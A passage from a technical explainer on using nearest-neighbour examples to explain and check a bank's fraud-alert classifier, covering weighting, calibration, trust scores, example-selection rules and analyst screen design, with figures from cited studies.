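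If the payment in the example turns out to be fraud, width 0.3 has a loss of 0.35 and width 1.0 has a loss of 0.79. If it turns out to be legitimate, the losses are 1.21 and 0.60. We therefore can't choose a width from one payment, but we can by comparing losses over several thousand. The log loss also penalizes very narrow widths heavily, because they often produce votes close to 0 or 1 and some of those will be wrong.

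When labelled cases are scarce, each case can be the query in turn, with all the others as the case base. The protein study evaluated its embeddings this way. Such leave-one-out evaluation would be risky for payments, because a stolen card often produces several nearly identical frauds within an hour. Each would have the others as neighbours, and a very narrow width would look excellent. It is safer to keep all of a card's payments on one side of the split, and to use held-out payments that are more recent than the case base, as they will be in practice.

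The procedure above picks the setting that best predicts outcomes, which is right for a claim about outcomes. If the bank wants the vote to track the classifier, it should instead compare the votes with the classifier's scores on the held-out payments. The best width can differ between the two targets, especially if the classifier makes systematic mistakes. Either way, the bank needs a third set of payments to report how well the chosen setting works, because that setting will look slightly too good on the payments used to choose it.

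Published values of k are little help. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, searched over possible values and chose 75 neighbours per layer. Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, mostly got the largest gains in accuracy from a single neighbour, on datasets of 50,000 images where more distant neighbours were often of the wrong class. Dong and colleagues found that k made little difference compared with the choice of network layer. The number of neighbours that vote can also differ from the number displayed, so if 75 payments vote and the analyst sees five, the screen should show both numbers.

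The bank should not adjust the width for an individual payment. At a width of 0.2, the vote in the example would be 0.83, almost the same as the classifier's 0.82. But the effective number would be 1.6, and the apparent agreement would come almost entirely from giving payment A most of the weight.

### Measuring agreement with the classifier

A bank that shows neighbours next to a score should know how often the two agree. It can measure the share of held-out payments for which the vote and the score fall on the same side of the alert threshold, or the average size of the gap between them. With a threshold of 0.5, the vote and the score in the example agree under inverse distance and the narrow Gaussian, and disagree under the other two rules. The gap is 0.22 for inverse distance, 0.12 for the narrow Gaussian, 0.42 for equal weights and 0.37 for the wide Gaussian.

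The first measure can be very misleading when one class is rare. If the classifier and the vote each independently flagged 1% of payments at random, they would still agree on about 98% of payments, nearly all of them payments that neither had flagged. The bank should report agreement separately for the payments the classifier flags, since those are the ones analysts see.

The bank should also check the direction of the gaps, because a vote that is consistently higher than the score may mean the case base contains too much fraud. The bank can correct for this by multiplying each example's raw weight by its class's natural frequency divided by that class's frequency in the case base. Suppose fraud makes up half the case base but only 1% of real payments of the relevant kind. Each fraud's weight is then multiplied by 0.02 and each legitimate payment's by 1.98, and a vote of 0.70 becomes about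 0.02. The classifier's score may need a similar correction if the bank trained it on the same balanced data.

Two other things can make agreement look better than it is. The first is the layer that supplies the embedding. As Schneider points out, a network with enough capacity classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, so its final outputs are similar for all the examples of a class. Neighbours found using those outputs will mostly have the label that the classifier predicts. High agreement is therefore easy to get and is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

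The second is a vote that includes the classifier's own output. Schneider's method takes 88% of its final output from the network's output for the query and 12% from the average of the outputs for three neighbours. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the result matched the network's original prediction about 99% of the time, as expected when the neighbours have such a small share. If the bank used these proportions, the new payment's score could not fall below 0.72 even if the classifier gave all three neighbours a score of zero. The queries whose predictions did change tended to be farther from their neighbours than average, in regions where the network had few training examples.

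### What to do when the vote and the score disagree

The first step is to compute a second vote, using the classifier's scores for the neighbours instead of their labels. Suppose the classifier scores A to E at 0.91, 0.79, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.15. At width 0.3, the weighted average of these scores is 0.85, close to the new payment's 0.82, so the classifier scores this payment much like its neighbours. The vote from the labels is lower, at 0.70, mainly because investigators cleared B, which the classifier scored at 0.79. Someone should check that B's label is correct before treating B as a false alarm.

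If the neighbours' scores averaged 0.30, the problem would instead be that the classifier separates the new payment from cases that are similar according to the distance, perhaps because of a rule like the $10,000 threshold. The bank should then either look for a distance closer to what the classifier computes or present the list only as a record of past cases.

A third possibility is that all the neighbours are far away. Then neither vote means much, and the screen should show the analyst that the case base contains no comparable cases.

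The software should not drop neighbours or change the width to hide the disagreement in any of these situations. Some explanations in Dodge's experiment on reoffending pointed away from the prediction they accompanied, so the problem is not rare. To decide what the analyst should do about a disagreement, the bank can collect old payments on which the vote and the score disagreed, and count how often each was right. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of those and on 5% of the rest, disagreement is a good reason for a closer look. If the two error rates are about the same, the vote adds nothing to the score.

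### Classifiers that predict with the weights

The bank could avoid the disagreement altogether by making the weighted vote its classifier, which would turn the neighbours into a built-in explanation.

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) does this with a small change to an ordinary neural network. It removes softmax, the last step that turns the network's final numbers into probabilities, and uses those numbers as an embedding. The probability of a class is its training examples' share of the total Gaussian weight. The paper fixes the Gaussian's width in advance, because the network can learn to spread its embeddings out to suit. Computing every distance at every step would be too slow, so during training the network predicts each example only from the others in its small batch. Each pass through the data took about 50% longer than for the ordinary network.

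Wang and Sabuncu use nearly the same design with the exponential rule. They also tested voting with only one training image per class, the one whose embedding was closest to the class average. This raised the error rate by less than one percentage point compared with using the whole training set. *GraphNNK* (2026) instead shortens the list by choosing non-negative weights that bring the weighted sum of the neighbours' embeddings as close as possible to the query's embedding. Most weights come out as zero, and a near-duplicate of a neighbour that already has weight can add little to the fit.

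*Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) presents NN-kNN, a model that learns a radius for each stored case. A query identical to the case activates it almost fully, and a query outside the radius hardly activates it. The model multiplies each activation by a learned weight for that case, adds the results for each class, and predicts the class with the highest total. An analyst could see when a payment is unlike anything on file, because it would hardly activate any case, whereas a fixed k would still return k cases, however distant.

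*Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) introduces a type of network that comes in two forms. The single-branch form has one output for each training example. It learns to identify the example that matches its input, and it predicts that example's label. In the two-branch form, one branch predicts the class and the other selects a training example. The paper presents both forms as explainable by design, but the explanation isn't built into the second, because the class prediction doesn't come from the selected example, even though the branches are trained together. In one test on handwritten digits, the class branch was 98.9% accurate, while the top example from the other branch showed the right digit only 80% of the time.

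It takes less computation to leave the trained network as it is and replace only its output layer. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) ran a k-nearest-neighbour classifier on embeddings from language models they had already trained for the task. Dong and colleagues' image classifier works in the same way. In the designs of Card and colleagues and of Wang and Sabuncu, training pushes examples of the same class together because the loss depends on the weighted vote. A frozen network has had no such training, and its layers can differ a lot. On a set of small colour photographs, Dong and colleagues matched the network's accuracy with layers 16 and 19, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. The layer therefore also needs to be chosen using held-out cases.

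The table compares accuracy with and without an ordinary output layer. For provenance networks, the accuracy with an ordinary output layer comes from the class branch of the two-branch version.

| Design | Task | Ordinary output | Prediction from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | Loan records | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Card and colleagues | Forest type from map data | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| Wang and Sabuncu | Photographs, 100 classes | 73.1% | 72.4% |
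| Wang and Sabuncu | Aircraft models | 50.6% | 60.1% |
| Su and colleagues | Toxic statements | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| Su and colleagues | Logical relation of two sentences | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | Photographs, 10 classes | 68.9% | 68.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | House numbers | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Kayyam and colleagues, single branch | Photographs, 10 classes | 83.2% | 65.1% |
| Kayyam and colleagues, single branch | Photographs, 100 classes | 37.1% | 17.0% |

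Apart from the single-branch provenance network, these designs lose very little accuracy. The result on the loan records is the most encouraging for a bank, since they are a large table of financial data with two classes. Forest type was the only one of Card and colleagues' nine datasets on which the loss was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Wang and Sabuncu's results varied more. The same network gained almost ten percentage points on aircraft and about three on bird species, but lost slightly on dog breeds.

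Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Ye and colleagues compared their model with a very small image network, and they trained all their models until test accuracy stopped improving, which inflates every figure. Their design also worked badly on top of a frozen network, so the bank could not simply attach it to its existing classifier. On the ten-class photographs, the design was 58.5% accurate, compared with 64.7% for a plain nearest-neighbour classifier using the same embeddings.

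Overall accuracy can also hide a drop in the share of fraud caught, which would matter more to a fraud team. On the toxic statements in the table, Su and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier was slightly more accurate than the language model, but the share of toxic statements it caught was 5.6 percentage points lower.

Single-branch provenance networks also scale poorly. With 60,000 training images, the final layer had about 123 million of the network's 129 million parameters. A bank with 50 million stored payments would need a final layer more than 800 times as large. Kayyam and colleagues acknowledge that the branch that names examples becomes less accurate as the training set grows, and they suggest indexing only a selected part of the data.

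Even a built-in explanation is complete only if it includes every example that affected the prediction. Card and colleagues' classifier gives some weight to every training example, and they found that for most test cases, the label was not certain until a substantial proportion of the training examples had been counted. A short list still usually gave the same label. The five nearest examples matched the full training set's label on 98% of loans but only 77% of forest-type cases, and using the nearest 100 raised the forest-type figure to just 83%. A bank with such a classifier should measure this agreement on its own data before it presents five payments as the explanation.

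Su and colleagues add that neighbours used in this way explain the new classifier, not the network that supplied the embeddings. The two can make different predictions, so the bank would have to use the new classifier's score, rather than the network's 0.82, to decide which payments to review.

### Using neighbours to flag unreliable predictions

A bank that keeps its classifier can still use the neighbours to judge how much to trust a score. The simplest measure is the share of neighbours whose label matches the prediction, which is 0.40 for the payment in the example. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (Papernot and McDaniel) extends this idea to every layer of the network and tests whether the amount of disagreement is unusual.

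Suppose the bank's classifier is a network with four hidden layers. For the new payment, the software finds the 75 nearest training examples at each layer and collects their 300 labels, of which 210 are fraud and 90 are legitimate. The candidate label "fraud" therefore has 90 neighbours against it, and "legitimate" has 210. The software has already counted the neighbours against the true label of each of 1,000 calibration cases, which are labelled payments that the network never trained on. If 150 of these cases had at least 90 neighbours against their true label, "fraud" gets a value of 0.15. If 20 had at least 210, "legitimate" gets 0.02.

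The method predicts the label with the highest value, here fraud. That value, 0.15, is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is one minus the second-highest value, or 0.98. The payment fits fraud much better than the alternative, but not especially well, because 85% of the calibration cases had fewer neighbours with a different label. An ordinary score of 0.82 doesn't show whether a payment looks like a mixture of both classes or like neither.

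Predicting in this way barely affected accuracy. It was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, found differences of at most 0.4 points on five text tasks. (They stored the network's predictions for the training examples, where Papernot and McDaniel stored the true labels, so their measure depends less on outcomes and more on what the network treats as alike.)

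Credibility was most useful for kinds of input the network had never seen. When Papernot and McDaniel showed letters to a network trained on digits, the network's confidence averaged 33% and credibility averaged 6%. When they showed pictures of animals and vehicles to a network trained on house numbers, the figures were 52% and 15%. Many of the test images where the method contradicted the recorded label with high credibility turned out to have a wrong or doubtful label. On ordinary test images, however, the network's confidence was closer to its actual accuracy than credibility was, so a credibility of 0.15 does not mean a 15% chance of being right.

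Fraud raises two difficulties that were absent from these tests. Frauds are rare and often sit among legitimate payments, so many of a typical fraud's neighbours may be legitimate. If nearly all the calibration cases are legitimate, even an ordinary fraud will also look unusual by comparison. The bank can address this second difficulty by comparing each candidate label only with calibration cases of the same class.

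The other difficulty is that fraudsters adapt. Papernot and McDaniel tested an attack by someone who knew the training data and altered images so that the first layer would place them near examples of another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of digits and 70.0% of house numbers. They point out that the successful images had often changed enough to look ambiguous to a person. Someone checking the images might therefore notice a problem, but a doctored payment record has no such visible flaw.

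In a weighted vote, a low total of raw weights is a similar warning sign. Card and colleagues found that their classifier, like an ordinary network, can give high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in its training data, for the reason shown earlier with the distances multiplied by ten. Their credibility measure compares the total raw weight for the predicted class with the totals for calibration cases, so an input that is far from everything gets a low value whatever its vote. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) sets two thresholds, a maximum distance and a minimum number of stored images within that distance. More predictions pass if the maximum distance is raised, and the bank would have to decide how many payments its staff can review.

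*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) uses a ratio of two distances:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

For the payment in the example, the nearest legitimate payment is at 0.4 and the nearest fraud, A, is at 0.2, which gives a score of 2. Before computing the score, the method discards the most isolated examples of each class. If it discarded A, the nearest fraud would be C at 0.5 and the score would drop to 0.8, meaning the payment is closer to the legitimate class. An analyst would do well to look at A first among the listed examples, because the score depends so much on it.

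Scores like these can be combined with the classifier's own output. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) trains a second model that takes both as input and predicts whether the classifier is right. In tests on credit-card defaults, the second model generally lowered the score of misclassified cases, especially where the neighbours were close together.

*Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes a malware detection system in which the average share of the neighbours' vote was at least 0.58 for correct classifications and about 0.51 for wrong ones. The paper proposes sending anything below 0.52 to a language model for a second opinion. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small, and averages don't show how many correct classifications would also fall below 0.52. A bank needs to know both the share of errors that a threshold catches and the share of correct predictions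 that it sends for review.

No measure of disagreement can detect an error that the neighbours share. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) warns that all the cases in a region may get the same wrong answer, and a measure based on neighbours will then report high certainty. A new type of fraud could produce this result. If investigators cleared the first dozen payments because nobody recognised the pattern, the thirteenth would have close neighbours all labelled legitimate, and a classifier trained on those labels would also predict that it was legitimate.

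## Choosing which examples to show

A weighted vote can use 75 payments, but an analyst with a queue of alerts will look at perhaps five. Changing the rule that picks those five can reverse the impression they give, even if the classifier, the distances and the weights stay the same.

Suppose the bank's case base holds three more frauds: F at a distance of 1.2 from the new payment, G at 1.5 and H at 1.9. Suppose also that B and C closely resemble each other, although investigators labelled them differently, and that D and E closely resemble each other too. Five common rules would then produce these lists:

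| Rule | Payments shown | Frauds | What the list hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of any label | A, B, C, D, E | 2 of 5 | Whether slightly more distant payments look the same |
| Nearest with the predicted label | A, C, F, G, H | 5 of 5 | B, D and E, all closer than F |
| Nearest from each label | A, B | 1 of 2 | How common each outcome is nearby |
| Predicted label, closest to the other class | C | 1 of 1 | B, the legitimate payment used to find C |
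| Varied set of three | A, B, D | 1 of 3 | C, a fraud very like B |

### Filtering by label

If the software chooses examples by distance alone, their mix of labels is evidence of how similar payments turned out. This rule is therefore the best default for a claim about outcomes, but it can still produce a poor list. If a thief used one stolen card six times in an hour, the five nearest payments may all belong to the same theft. A flagged payment may also have five legitimate neighbours, which leaves the analyst with no fraud to compare it with.

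Searching only the examples with the predicted label avoids that second problem. Liu and colleagues call this use of examples "justification". For the new payment, the software replaces B, D and E with F, G and H, so the analyst sees five frauds out of five. But the analyst would see five frauds beside every payment the classifier flags, including every false alarm, so seeing them here is no evidence that this payment is fraudulent. A weighted vote over the listed payments would be 1.00 under any formula, compared with 0.60 for the unfiltered five with inverse-distance weights. The distances still carry some information, since a false alarm will often be farther from known frauds. But the analyst can't tell much from F's distance of 1.2 without knowing that three legitimate payments are closer.

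A worse rule pairs the nearest example of the predicted label with the furthest example of the other label. Liu and colleagues used this "persuasive" display only to test their embeddings, and warned that it would probably cause over-reliance and might be unethical in practice. Their simulated person, who judged insects by irrelevant features, was 75.9% accurate when shown the nearest example of each class and 100% accurate with the persuasive display. The simulated person improved without learning anything about insects, because the display steered every answer towards the predicted label, which was always correct in this simulation. If the classifier had made mistakes, the display would have steered answers towards those too.

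### One example from each likely class

One fix is to show the nearest example of each label. Liu and colleagues used this display in their tests with people and call it "neutral decision support". The bank's analyst would see A and B, at distances of 0.2 and 0.4, and could ask which one the new payment resembles more. However, the screen would always contain one fraud and one legitimate payment, so it would look the same even if A were the only fraud among the nearest 200 payments.

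A classifier with 200 classes has too many rival classes to show an example from each. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes the nearest example from each of the classes that the classifier ranks as most likely, and calls these probable-class nearest neighbours. The test used photographs of 200 bird species, 300 that the classifier had labelled correctly and 300 that it had labelled wrongly. Each of 60 lay participants saw 30 of these photographs, one at a time, alongside the predicted species and five training photographs, and had to accept or reject the prediction. For 33 participants, all five training photographs showed the predicted species, while the other 27 saw one photograph of each of the five most likely species.

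| | Predicted species only | Five likeliest species |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |

Participants who saw only the predicted species accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong predictions. Many birds look alike, so a tern wrongly labeled a Caspian tern will look convincing beside five Caspian terns. Seeing rival species made people more doubtful in general, so they also rejected more of the correct predictions. But the gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions grew from 13 percentage points to 29, which means they got better at telling the two apart.

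The ten-point gain depends on half the predictions being wrong. The classifier was right on 88.59% of the full test set. If participants accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates on a set like that, they would be about 83% accurate with the predicted species only and 76% accurate with the five likeliest species. In every 1,000 photographs, the second display would help them catch about 31 more errors, but they would also reject about 99 more correct predictions. The two displays break even when the classifier is right about 71% of the time. (All this assumes that people would not become more trusting as errors became rarer, which they might.)

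Fraud alerts differ because an analyst sees only the payments that the classifier has flagged, many of which may be legitimate. If 30% of the bank's alerts were real frauds, the same rates would give 43% accuracy with frauds only and 58% with rivals. The bank should not rely on these exact figures, because the study tested lay bird-watchers rather than fraud analysts, and a missed fraud may cost far more than a needless investigation. But the study is a good reason not to show analysts only frauds as examples.

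The classifier in the experiment also used probable-class neighbours to make its predictions. A second network compared the query photograph with the nearest example from each of the ten most likely classes, and the software multiplied each class's original probability by its similarity score. For one photograph of a lazuli bunting, the original classifier gave 57% to indigo bunting, 24% to blue grosbeak and 16% to lazuli bunting. The similarity scores were 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98, so the products were 0, 0.09 and 0.16, and lazuli bunting, the correct species, ranked first. The method raised accuracy on the birds from 85.83% to 88.59%, but the combined system took about seven times as long to run.

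### Cases near the decision boundary

All these rules except the persuasive one look for the closest example of some kind. In *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004), the case-based reasoning researchers Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues observed that the nearest neighbour may not be the best case to explain a prediction. They preferred a case that lies between the query and the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes.

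Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, illustrate this choice with a conversation in a bar. A woman tells her friend that he is over the legal limit for driving, and mentions a recently convicted driver. The comparison is fair if the driver had the same sex, weight, meal and number of drinks as the friend. It is stronger if the driver had drunk less or weighed more, because someone less likely to be over the limit was over it anyway. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument. To make the same kind of argument that her friend is under the limit, she would need someone lighter who had eaten less or drunk more and had still passed the test.

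Doyle and colleagues had an expert draw a curve for every combination of field and class, showing how convincing a difference in that field would be. In a small test, an expert preferred the case chosen using these curves to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

Bridge and Cummins dropped the curves. Their simplest rule finds the case of the other class nearest to the query, then shows the case of the predicted class most similar to that opposing case. For the new payment, the nearest legitimate case is B, and the fraud most like B is C. A stricter version requires the example to be closer to the query than the opposing case is. C is at a distance of 0.5 from the payment and B is at 0.4, so the software would show A instead. A third version prefers the case with the most fields whose values lie between those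 of the query and the opposing case.

They tried the rules on records of 127 people who had taken a breath test in Dublin pubs one evening. Thirty staff and students from their department each compared six pairs of examples and said which was more convincing. The simplest rule beat the curves by 27 votes to 2, with one tie. This is weak evidence that such cases are useful, because every prediction in the comparisons was correct, participants judged how convincing the examples were rather than making decisions with them, and none of the pairs included the plain nearest neighbour. The claim that a boundary case is better than the nearest one therefore rests mainly on one expert's nine comparisons.

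Bridge and Cummins acknowledge that their rules search near the boundary, where cases with wrong values tend to lie. Showing a single persuasive case can also hide a close vote. In their example, two neighbours with similarities of 0.4 each indicate that a driver is over the limit, and one with a similarity of 0.75 indicates the opposite. The vote is 0.8 to 0.75, but the explanation would show one case that makes the result look secure. They suggest retrieving a case for each closely competing outcome. They also concede that the explanation is less faithful because the case shown may not be one of the neighbours that voted.

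Fraud adds another difficulty because someone has to know which differences make a case weaker. More alcohol always makes a driver more likely to be over the limit, but a smaller payment is not always less suspicious, because thieves often try a stolen card on something cheap first. An old fraud of €15 therefore does little to strengthen the case against a payment of €900. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) note in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that users may not see the relevance of a case if it was selected using knowledge they lack.

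Researchers now call such cases semi-factuals, or "even if" explanations, as in "even if the friend had drunk less, he would still be over the limit." *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (Aryal and Keane, 2024) compared eight ways of finding or generating them on seven datasets, including loans and credit-card defaults. None did best on most of the five measures. A version of the Bridge and Cummins approach tended to find realistic cases, because it selects real ones, but it came last for stability on six of the seven datasets. A tiny change to the query could produce a very different example, which would be hard to explain to an analyst who had just seen two almost identical alerts.

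Aryal and Keane also complain that the few user studies have design flaws. Their later paper, *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), adds a reason to each "even if" statement, such as a good credit score that would have got a larger loan approved. Fifteen participants found the statements with reasons more useful in 69% of choices about accepted loans and 80% of choices about refused ones, but the study did not test whether the reasons improved their decisions.

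### Typical and varied examples

A case near the boundary is usually not typical of its class. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) instead showed typical examples of the predicted class. They computed a median image for each class and chose the three training images closest to it in the regions that mattered most to the classifier. Among 98 people judging digits in Kannada, an Indian script, those who saw typical examples rated wrong predictions as less correct than those who saw nearest neighbours did. The two groups rated correct predictions about the same.

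Typical examples make it easier to notice a case that doesn't fit, but they are not evidence about the individual case. Ford and Keane's ranking formula includes the predicted class but not the query, so, as written, it would show the analyst the same three frauds beside every alert, as a reminder of what fraud usually looks like. People may also give typical examples less weight, since participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues considered distant examples less reliable.

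Another approach is to choose the examples as a set, so that each one adds something. A standard way to do this is to maximise coverage:

coverage(S) = Σᵢ max over j in S of sim(i, j)

Here S is the set of chosen examples, i runs over the candidates, and sim is the similarity between two examples. Each candidate's contribution is its similarity to the chosen example most like it. Suppose B and C have a similarity of 0.9, as do D and E, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.3. The three nearest payments, A, B and C, have a coverage of 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 3.6. Replacing C with D raises it to 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9 = 4.8, because C still has a close match in B, while D and E had no close match among A, B and C.

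This handles six payments from one stolen card well. But the similarity calculation ignores labels, so it treats C as redundant even though C was fraud and B was not. The mix of labels in a varied set is no longer an estimate of how often similar payments were fraudulent.

### Testing a set by rebuilding a gradient

In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth test whether a few examples are jointly relevant to a prediction. They take the test case's loss gradient and try to rebuild it as a weighted average of the gradients of the chosen examples, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. The score is

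score = 10 × log₁₀( average ‖g‖² / average ‖g − ĝ‖² )

where g is the real gradient and ĝ is the rebuilt one. A score of 0 decibels (dB) means that the examples do no better than a list of zeros. At 10 dB the squared error is a tenth of the gradient's squared length, and at −10 dB it is ten times as large.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models and explained their outputs for 1,000 test cases, with about 86,600 training examples to choose from. They ranked the examples with two gradient-based estimates of influence, called DataInf and LESS, and with a keyword search that counts shared words. For sets of ten examples, the results were:

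| Ranking | Top ten | Ten chosen partly or wholly for coverage (best setting) | Bottom ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf | −22.87 dB | −19.54 dB | −0.14 dB |
| LESS | −22.28 dB | −19.28 dB | −0.14 dB |
| Shared words | 22.24 dB | 30.00 dB | −1.01 dB |

Ten random examples scored −2.57 dB, so showing the examples with the highest estimated influence was much worse than choosing at random. Schoenegger and Roth point to earlier findings that the top-ranked examples often repeat one another or are outliers that rank highly for many different test cases.

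Their remedy starts with the 100 highest-ranked examples and adds one at a time, each time choosing the example with the highest value of

(added coverage + 1)^λ / cost^(1−λ)

Examples that rank higher get a lower penalty. Setting λ to 0 reproduces the original ranking, and setting it to 1 considers only coverage. The keyword search scored best at λ = 0.5, which balances ranking and coverage, while coverage alone reduced its score to 15.50 dB. For the influence estimates, coverage raised the score by about 3 dB, but the sets still scored far below random ones.

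The random baseline may be misleading, because the score depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction. The weights must sum to one, so a set of examples whose gradients point in exactly the right direction but are ten times too long would score −19 dB. Examples with almost no gradient would score close to 0 dB, because they rebuild almost nothing. That may be why the *least* influential examples appear to do so well, and their scores are not a reason for a bank to show its analysts irrelevant payments.

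Schoenegger and Roth also checked the score by training the models for one more step on each chosen set. Across all sets, the score had almost no correlation (0.09) with how much the extra step supported the original output, but the correlation was 0.58 among sets that scored above 0 dB. The models were small (0.5 to 1 billion parameters), and no users took part. The results are a good reason to test a selection rule separately from the ranking behind it, but they don't show which payments would help a bank's analysts.

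### How many to show, and how to summarise the rest

Research offers little guidance on how many examples to show. Nguyen and colleagues showed five to keep the screen readable, and Ford and Keane showed three, but neither study tested different numbers with users.

When there are many classes, the bank can calculate how many rival classes to show. Before re-ranking, Nguyen and colleagues' bird classifier ranked the correct species first for 85.86% of photographs, in its top two for 93.10% and in its top five for 97.48%. Showing one rival alongside the predicted species would therefore include the correct species for about half of the classifier's errors, and showing four would include it for about four-fifths.

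With only two labels, a sensible compromise is to show the five nearest payments but, if all five have the same label, replace the fifth with the nearest payment that has the other label. The screen should mark this replacement as an addition from farther away. For the payment in the example, the analyst would see A to E. If the five nearest payments were all legitimate, the analyst would see the first four and the nearest fraud.

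Five examples are still too few to support a claim about the fraud rate, so the screen should also summarize a larger group, such as the 75 nearest payments. If those 75 were a random sample of payments of this kind and 30 were fraud, the 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate would be about 30% to 50%. With two frauds out of five, it would be about 5% to 85%. The larger group is also less similar to the new payment, so the summary should give its range of distances from that payment. If 40% of the nearest five payments were fraud but 8% of the nearest 75 were, the analyst should see both figures.

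The summary should count cards as well as payments, because 20 frauds on one stolen card are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. It should also give the usual share of fraud among alerts, because a 40% share is alarming if the usual share is 10% but reassuring if it is 60%. If the bank does filter by label, the screen should show how many closer payments the filter removed. For the list of five frauds, it could show "3 legitimate payments are closer than the third fraud shown".

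For an unfiltered list, the summary can fit in two lines: "Showing the 5 nearest of 75 similar payments. 30 of the 75 were fraud, on 22 different cards. Usually, 25% of alerts are fraud." The analyst should be able to open the other 70.

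## Showing similarities and differences to the analyst

So far the five payments on the analyst's screen have come with only a distance and a label. The analyst can't tell how the classifier scored payment B, whether a distance of 0.4 is close, or how B differs from the new payment. A fuller display could look like this:

| | New payment | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | unknown | fraud | legitimate | fraud | legitimate | legitimate |
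| Classifier's score | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Distance | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Similarity weight | | 43% | 21% | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| Amount | €900 | €940 | €780 | €750 | **€420** | **€390** |
| Shop's country | abroad | abroad | abroad | abroad | **home** | **home** |
| Time | 03:10 | 02:50 | 01:30 | 01:10 | **22:40** | **21:50** |
| Earlier payments to this shop | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | **3** | **4** |

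Bold marks the differences: another country, an amount that differs by more than 25%, a time that differs by more than three hours, or any earlier payment to the shop. Someone at the bank has to set these limits, and they don't have to match how the software calculates distance.

The outcome and the score should appear next to each other so the analyst can see where the classifier has been wrong. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, one participant saw that the model had priced every similar house too low and raised their own estimate to compensate. Another participant found it hard to infer anything from the errors when they went in both directions.

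*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* recommends a separate colour for cases whose label nobody has verified. It also suggests showing each case's age, because fraud schemes change. To test the value of showing similarity, the paper used a simulated analyst, whose confidence in an alert was the share of its neighbours that were fraud. This analyst ranked alerts worst on all four datasets when it ignored how close the neighbours were. A real analyst won't calculate a weighted vote in their head, so the screen should show the result of the vote as well as the weights.

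A payment record may have 50 fields, too many to compare at a glance. The screen can show the few that have the most weight in the distance calculation, plus any others with large differences, and keep the rest one click away. If the distance comes from an embedding, however, the matching fields may not be the reason the two payments are close together.

### What a similarity of 0.9 means

Many systems show similarity as a number up to 1, but what that number means can depend on the model, and 0.9 does not mean "90% the same". Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six sentence-embedding models on the same 1,379 pairs of sentences, which people had already rated for similarity. With one model, 17.5% of the pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and with another, 84.5% did. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 for one model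 and 0.19 for another.

The models ranked the pairs by similarity in mostly the same order. Their cosines were on different scales because each model places its embeddings in a narrow region, where even unrelated sentences have a high cosine. The bank could have the same problem whenever it retrains its classifier, so a cosine of 0.9 might be unusually high in the March version but ordinary in the April version.

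Tacheny fitted a curve for each model that converts its cosines to the scale of human ratings. On new pairs, the average gap between score and rating fell from as much as 0.36 to less than 0.04. The curve always rises, so it doesn't change which neighbours are nearest. But the converted values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets rated under different instructions. A bank that wanted such a scale would need its own analysts to rate pairs of payments.

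A percentile takes less work, provided the bank compares the distance between the new payment and A, the nearest stored payment, with the right set of distances. Comparing it with the distances from the new payment to every other stored payment is useless. In a case base of a million payments, the nearest one is always closer than 99.9999% of the case base, even when it is nothing like the new payment.

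The bank should instead compare A with the nearest neighbours of other alerts. It can take 10,000 past alerts that are not in the case base, find the nearest stored payment to each, and keep the 10,000 distances. If 6,200 of them are greater than A's distance of 0.2, A is a closer match than 62% of past alerts had. The bank should compare E, the fifth neighbour, with the fifth-nearest distances for the same alerts. If 3,500 of those are greater than E's distance of 1.0, E is closer than the fifth neighbours of 35% of past alerts. The flagged payment would then have one fairly close match and relatively few others nearby.

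The reference alerts should be newer than the case base, and the search should skip payments from the same card if it does so in normal use. The bank has to recalculate the distances when it retrains the classifier or adds many cases, since a larger case base tends to contain closer matches.

A percentile shows whether a match is unusually close, but not whether close matches tend to have the same outcome. The bank can check this with the same 10,000 alerts by counting, at each level of closeness, how often an alert and its nearest payment had the same outcome. It should compare the result with chance. If 25% of alerts are fraud, two alerts picked at random have the same outcome 62.5% of the time, so 70% agreement would be only slightly better than chance.

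### Adjusting for the differences

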